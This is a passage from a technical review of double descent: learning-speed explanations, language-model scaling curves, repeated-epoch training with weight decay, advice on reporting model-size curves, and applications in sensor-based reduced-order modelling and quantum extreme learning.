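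Several other studies support an explanation based on learning speeds. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives formulas for how a linear model changes during training and likewise attributes double descent to features learned at different scales. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested the idea by deleting the slow features, keeping only the 100 directions in which the images varied most, which held 90% of the variance. A deep network trained on these directions no longer showed double descent, but it was less accurate because the deleted directions had contained useful information. Calculating the best final-layer weights directly, instead of learning them step by step, also removed double descent, and accuracy was as good or better.

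The role of label noise is less clear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that removing the wrong labels eliminated double descent over training time. With the wrong labels present, a new output layer fitted to the network's internal features classified images better than the network itself. In the paper's account, the internal features deteriorate first, and the noisy labels then dominate the changes to the output layer.

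*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports the pattern in networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. It appeared with 7 million events in their natural, very unequal class proportions, but not with 800,000 events split equally among the classes. The paper suggests that unequal classes change how fast a network learns different features. However, the unequal data set was also almost nine times as large, so class balance may not be the only reason. The labels are correct because they come from the simulation, but the data can still be noisy, since collisions of different kinds can look alike.

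### Very wide networks on MNIST

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) show in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* that the training settings can also decide whether a very wide network predicts well. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. Test error fell a second time at widths between about 50 and 1,000 and then rose again, which they call "double ascent". They retrained a network with 5,000 hidden units in four ways, and the training loss was zero to three decimal places each time.

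| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

Kim, Sun and Liang attribute the second rise to insufficient training. Gradient descent approaches its limit very slowly after the training loss has reached zero, and raising the learning rate restored ordinary double descent. Using one learning rate for all sizes can therefore make the largest models look bad on a curve of test error against width.

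Insufficient training cannot be the whole explanation, though. When steps are small, the result of gradient descent depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, as in the filter. By that measure, 40,000 passes at 0.001 equal 4,000 passes at 0.01, and 100,000 passes at 0.001 are two and a half times as much training. The test losses still differed by a factor of ten. If the other settings were the same, the larger steps must have taken the network to a different solution, with different internal features. Kim, Sun and Liang's pictures of the features support this, since only the run at the higher rate had learned them well.

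They also froze the first layer at random values in networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units and trained only the second. Training error reached zero but test error was very large, which they take as evidence that good prediction requires learned features. But with 4,000 examples, a frozen network with 4,000 hidden units is a random-feature model exactly at its interpolation threshold, where a large test error is expected anyway. The fully trained network with 5,000 units is not far past that threshold. If a low learning rate keeps its first layer close to the random starting values, part of the "double ascent" may be the familiar peak, at the width where Kuzborskij and colleagues found it.

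## How to read a curve of test error against model size

Developers of language models plan large training runs from scaling curves, which show how test loss falls as models, data or computing power grow. If test loss peaked near the interpolation threshold in every family of models, some of these curves should show the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the best-known curves generally do not. They cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) on language models, and Zhai and colleagues (2022) on vision transformers, which process images with a similar kind of network.

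### Why scaling curves have no peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar's explanation, introduced earlier, is that ordinary training is already regularised, for instance by weight decay and early stopping. The theorems on tuned ridge penalties support this explanation.

A rival explanation is that these models never reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues note that scaling laws typically describe models with fewer parameters than training examples. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token serves as a label. Even if one parameter per label were enough to fit the data, such a model would have only a twentieth of the parameters required. Most language models are also trained on each piece of text only about once, so memorising it helps them little.

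The two explanations overlap, because stopping after a single pass through the data is a form of very early stopping. To separate them, one could train models of many sizes for one pass with no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. If explicit regularisation had been hiding a peak, the peak should now appear. If the models had instead trained too briefly to show one, it should appear only after enough passes to bring the training loss close to its minimum. The training loss at each size would also show how far the models are from fitting their data.

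Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) come closest to this experiment in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for 1 to 16 passes over the training data. In the single-pass runs, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 made test loss worse at every compute budget, which suggests there was little overfitting for a penalty to remove. The Chinchilla formula, in which loss can only fall as models grow, also explained 98.9% of the variation in 29 single-pass runs from an earlier study. These results favour the rival explanation but do not settle the question, because the weakest weight decay they tried was 0.1, not zero.

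A peak in test error may depend both on model size relative to the data and on the absence of regularisation. In the theoretical model of *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026), the loss peaks sharply where the limits set by the data and by the parameters are about equal. The paper attributes the peak to fitting without a ridge penalty, not to scaling laws as such.

### Many passes over limited text

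Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers on data in which a small fraction was repeated, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes their test-loss curve as non-monotonic. A year later, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole data sets. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new data. In their scaling formula, each extra pass helps less but never does harm. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting this formula.

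More recently, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models with repeated passes over 10 million to 100 million tokens. Test loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest test loss after fewer passes.

The upturn that Kim and colleagues saw on 200 million tokens with the usual weight decay was slight. The test loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model was at most about 0.02 higher than that of the 600-million-parameter model, and the best test loss was about 3.75. For comparison, retraining a 300-million-parameter model with new random seeds changed its loss by about 0.008 (one standard deviation). However, the smaller model also did slightly better on each of three larger data sets. The two models differed in depth as well as size, since the larger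 had 16 layers and the smaller 24. Overfitting still seems the more likely cause, because when every model made four passes over the data, training loss fell with size while test loss began to rise.

With weight decay tuned at each size, the fitted formula gives a loss of 3.51 at 600 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. When all the models used the value that was best for the smallest, 0.8, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

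Changing the weight decay can reverse a comparison between two kinds of model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked text. After many passes over 100 million tokens with a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model had the lower loss, 3.42 against 3.48.

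Lovelace and colleagues account for these effects by adding an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. For a model with N parameters, U different tokens and R extra passes after the first, the simplest version is

test loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training. The last term, the penalty, is zero for a single pass, whatever the model's size, and then grows with both the number of passes and the size. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%.

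They then used a more flexible version of the formula to choose the model size and number of passes for 250 million tokens, and trained models with those settings. The table gives the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the test loss, so lower is better.

| Computing operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.4 (350 million parameters, 6 passes) | 22.9 (350 million, 6 passes) |
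| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.9 (700 million, 5 passes) | 21.7 (550 million, 6 passes) |
| 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 passes) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 passes) |

With the usual weight decay, doubling the computation in the last step made the result slightly worse. With the stronger one, it kept improving.

None of these studies shows a second descent. The rise in test error at large sizes could be the near side of a peak or the right-hand side of an ordinary U. The formula of Lovelace and colleagues cannot show which, because its penalty grows with N without limit, and they acknowledge that it does not cover double descent. It is also unknown where the threshold would be. If it falls at one parameter per token, then with 200 million training tokens it would be at 200 million parameters, and Kim and colleagues tested models larger than that. Belkin and colleagues' rule puts the threshold at the number of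 examples multiplied by the number of classes. Since a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, that would be trillions of parameters.

Yang and colleagues analysed random-feature models that train repeatedly on the same batches. At the threshold where the number of features equals the number of examples, the test loss eventually grows with the square root of training time, even without label noise. When the two numbers differ by a fixed ratio, this growth stops. If language models behave similarly, extra passes over the data should raise test loss less in models far past the threshold than in those near it. In the experiments so far, larger models have overfitted sooner, with no sign yet that this trend reverses.

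The peak is therefore probably missing for different reasons in different settings. Models trained for one pass over their data seem to be too far from fitting it. With many passes, regularisation matters a great deal, but the default amount is too small. The best weight decay for Kim and colleagues' largest model was 32 times the default, so Jeffares and van der Schaar's explanation does not apply to developers who keep the default.

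### Sizes that are missing from the plot

A curve can also lack a peak because the plot includes too few models below the interpolation threshold. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits. On every training set, test error fell steadily as width increased from 2 to 10,000 hidden units. They report that 10 units or fewer were enough to fit each set perfectly, so nearly all the widths lie past the threshold and the curve shows only the second descent. Without the training errors, the plot would look like evidence against double descent.

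That explanation is doubtful for the largest set. With 60,000 images and ten classes, the rule of Belkin and colleagues puts the threshold at about 750 hidden units. Getting every class right takes fewer parameters than matching every output exactly, but probably not 75 times fewer. The stopping rule may be another reason for the smooth curve. Each run ended when the network converged or had no training errors, but Liu and Flanigan found that a peak forms only when training continues well beyond zero errors.

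A curve can also miss the peak if the model sizes tested are too far apart. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports no double descent in its experiments and gives two likely reasons: the peak is usually narrow enough to fall between the sizes tested, and the study recorded the best validation loss reached so far in each run, which hides any later rise.

A coarse grid of model sizes can miss a large rise in test error. In the earlier regression with 40 examples and 100 relevant features in random order, unpenalised fits with 5, 20 and 80 features have test errors of about 1.14, 1.72 and 0.89, but the fit with 38 features has an error of about 26.

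### One model family, several curves

The same regression can produce quite different curves of error against model size, depending on how the analyst sets the penalty. The table compares two fixed penalties with one tuned at each model size. As before, the signal strength is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. The values are approximate because they come from large-sample formulas.

| Features | λ = 4 at every size | λ = 84 at every size | λ tuned at each size |
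|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 1.43 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

A penalty of 4 is best for the largest model but far too weak for the others. With this penalty, test error rises with model size up to 40 features and falls after that, so studies that covered only one side of 40 would support opposite conclusions about size. Each conclusion would be right for models trained with that penalty, but neither would show the effect of size alone. At 40 features, a better penalty would remove 0.51 of the error.

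A penalty of 84 is the best one for 20 features. With this penalty, the curve has no peak, which shows only that the penalty is strong enough to prevent one. The curve supports "bigger is better" but understates the advantage, because the penalty is too strong for the largest model, whose error of 0.76 could be 0.66 with a weaker one.

Only the tuned curve compares each size with its best penalty. It justifies the claim that bigger is better in this family, for someone who can tune the penalty well. Tuning does not guarantee that bigger is better in other families. When the most useful features are added first, the tuned error is lowest at a small size and rises afterwards, so "bigger is worse" is a fair conclusion over that range.

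In this family, the best penalty falls from 94 at 10 features to 4 at 100, because a larger model leaves out less of the signal. In Kim and colleagues' language models, the best penalty increased with model size. Because the direction can differ, an analyst has to search for the best penalty at each size.

For an early-stopped curve, the analyst drops the penalty and stops gradient descent at the best moment for each model size. In this regression the errors are within 0.01 of the tuned column, so they support the same conclusion about size. They don't show the effect of longer training, which would make the test error much higher at 40 features.

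Early stopping and tuned weight decay are less interchangeable in neural networks. Kim and colleagues chose the best number of training passes at each model size, a form of early stopping, and the upturn still appeared. In their experiment, models with strong weight decay had a higher loss than the others for most of training and a lower one only near the end, so anyone comparing runs partway through would have chosen the wrong setting.

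### What a curve should report

To judge a claim about model size, readers need to know how the researchers produced each point on the curve. The cases above suggest that a plot should come with the following information.

- The training loss at each size, as well as the number of training errors. Without it, readers cannot tell which side of the threshold a model is on, or whether the sizes tested include the threshold at all.
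- Which settings the researchers tuned at each size, over what range, and whether the plot shows the final test loss or the best one during training. They should also say which runs they left out.
- The amount of label noise, including any that they added. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that more label noise raises the peak, so a curve from noisy labels may exaggerate what happens with clean ones.
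- The number of passes through the data, the number of updates and the amount of different data. A billion tokens seen once and 100 million seen ten times involve the same amount of computation, but the second run gives a model far more opportunity to memorise.
- Anything else that changed along the axis, such as depth, starting weights, or a switch from growing trees to averaging them.
- A second measure of complexity at the same points. For smoothers, the effective number of parameters at new inputs shows whether a second descent comes from lower variance. For networks, the weight norm is cheap to compute but depends on how the features are scaled.

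Some of these requirements take more compute than others. Researchers normally have the training loss already, while a search over weight decay multiplies the number of runs. Someone who can run a full search only for small models can at least check the largest model at a few stronger penalties. If its test error falls sharply, the original curve reflected the choice of penalty as much as the model size.

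### Whether double descent matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar class double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that rarely appears in real applications. They argue that explaining such an effect for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, but they see value in using it to test general theories of deep learning. In their view, it has already led to better ways of setting learning rates for different layers and to new thinking about memorisation.

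The language-model results both support and weaken this position. Good regularisation restored steady improvement, as its proponents would expect. But developers had been using weight decay that was much too weak for repeated data, and correcting it helped a lot. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match their best single model. Still, anyone who tuned weight decay carefully could have found this without knowing about double descent.

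Peaks cause more direct trouble in fields where people fit linear models without a penalty. One is reduced-order modelling, in which engineers describe a complicated state, such as the temperature of the whole sea surface, as a combination of a few typical patterns called modes, and estimate the amount of each mode from a few sensor readings. With r modes and p sensors, this is a least-squares problem with r unknowns and p equations, so the threshold is at p = r. The sensors act as training examples, so a curve of error against p shows the effect of sample size, not model size.

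In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) studied 1,727 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 44,219 points. They used 100 modes and up to 200 sensors, and tried sixteen combinations of sensor placement, noise, data and fitting method. Without regularisation, the error could spike near 100 sensors, and in some cases earlier. The spike appeared only when the fit magnified something outside the model, either noise in the readings or the weaker patterns that the 100 modes leave out. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike completely.

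Engineers commonly use as many sensors as modes, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice. They add that the documentation of a popular software package already showed the spike, but that nobody in the field had discussed it as a separate phenomenon.

In quantum extreme learning, a fixed quantum circuit turns each input into a set of features, and an ordinary computer fits a linear model to them. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how the circuit's design affects the peak in test error. Each feature is an average over m repeated measurements, or shots, so it contains random noise. This noise adds the measurement variance divided by m to each diagonal entry of the features' covariance matrix, much as a ridge penalty would.

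Suppose the largest and smallest eigenvalues of that matrix are 1 and 0.0001, and the measurement variance is 1 for every feature. Taking 100 shots adds 0.01 to both eigenvalues, which reduces their ratio from 10,000 to 100. A lower ratio tightens Meyer and colleagues' upper bound on the test error past the threshold, but it does not guarantee a lower error. Noisier features also carry less precise information about the input. This is a research method that is not yet widely used, so it is weaker evidence of practical importance than the sensor problem.

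A special theory of the sensor problem is useful even though, as Jeffares and van der Schaar could point out, a standard penalty solves the problem without one. Engineers can draw advice from the theory that they would be unlikely to reach otherwise. Klishin and colleagues found that combining a penalty with fewer sensors than modes reduced both reconstruction error and computation in reduced-order models.
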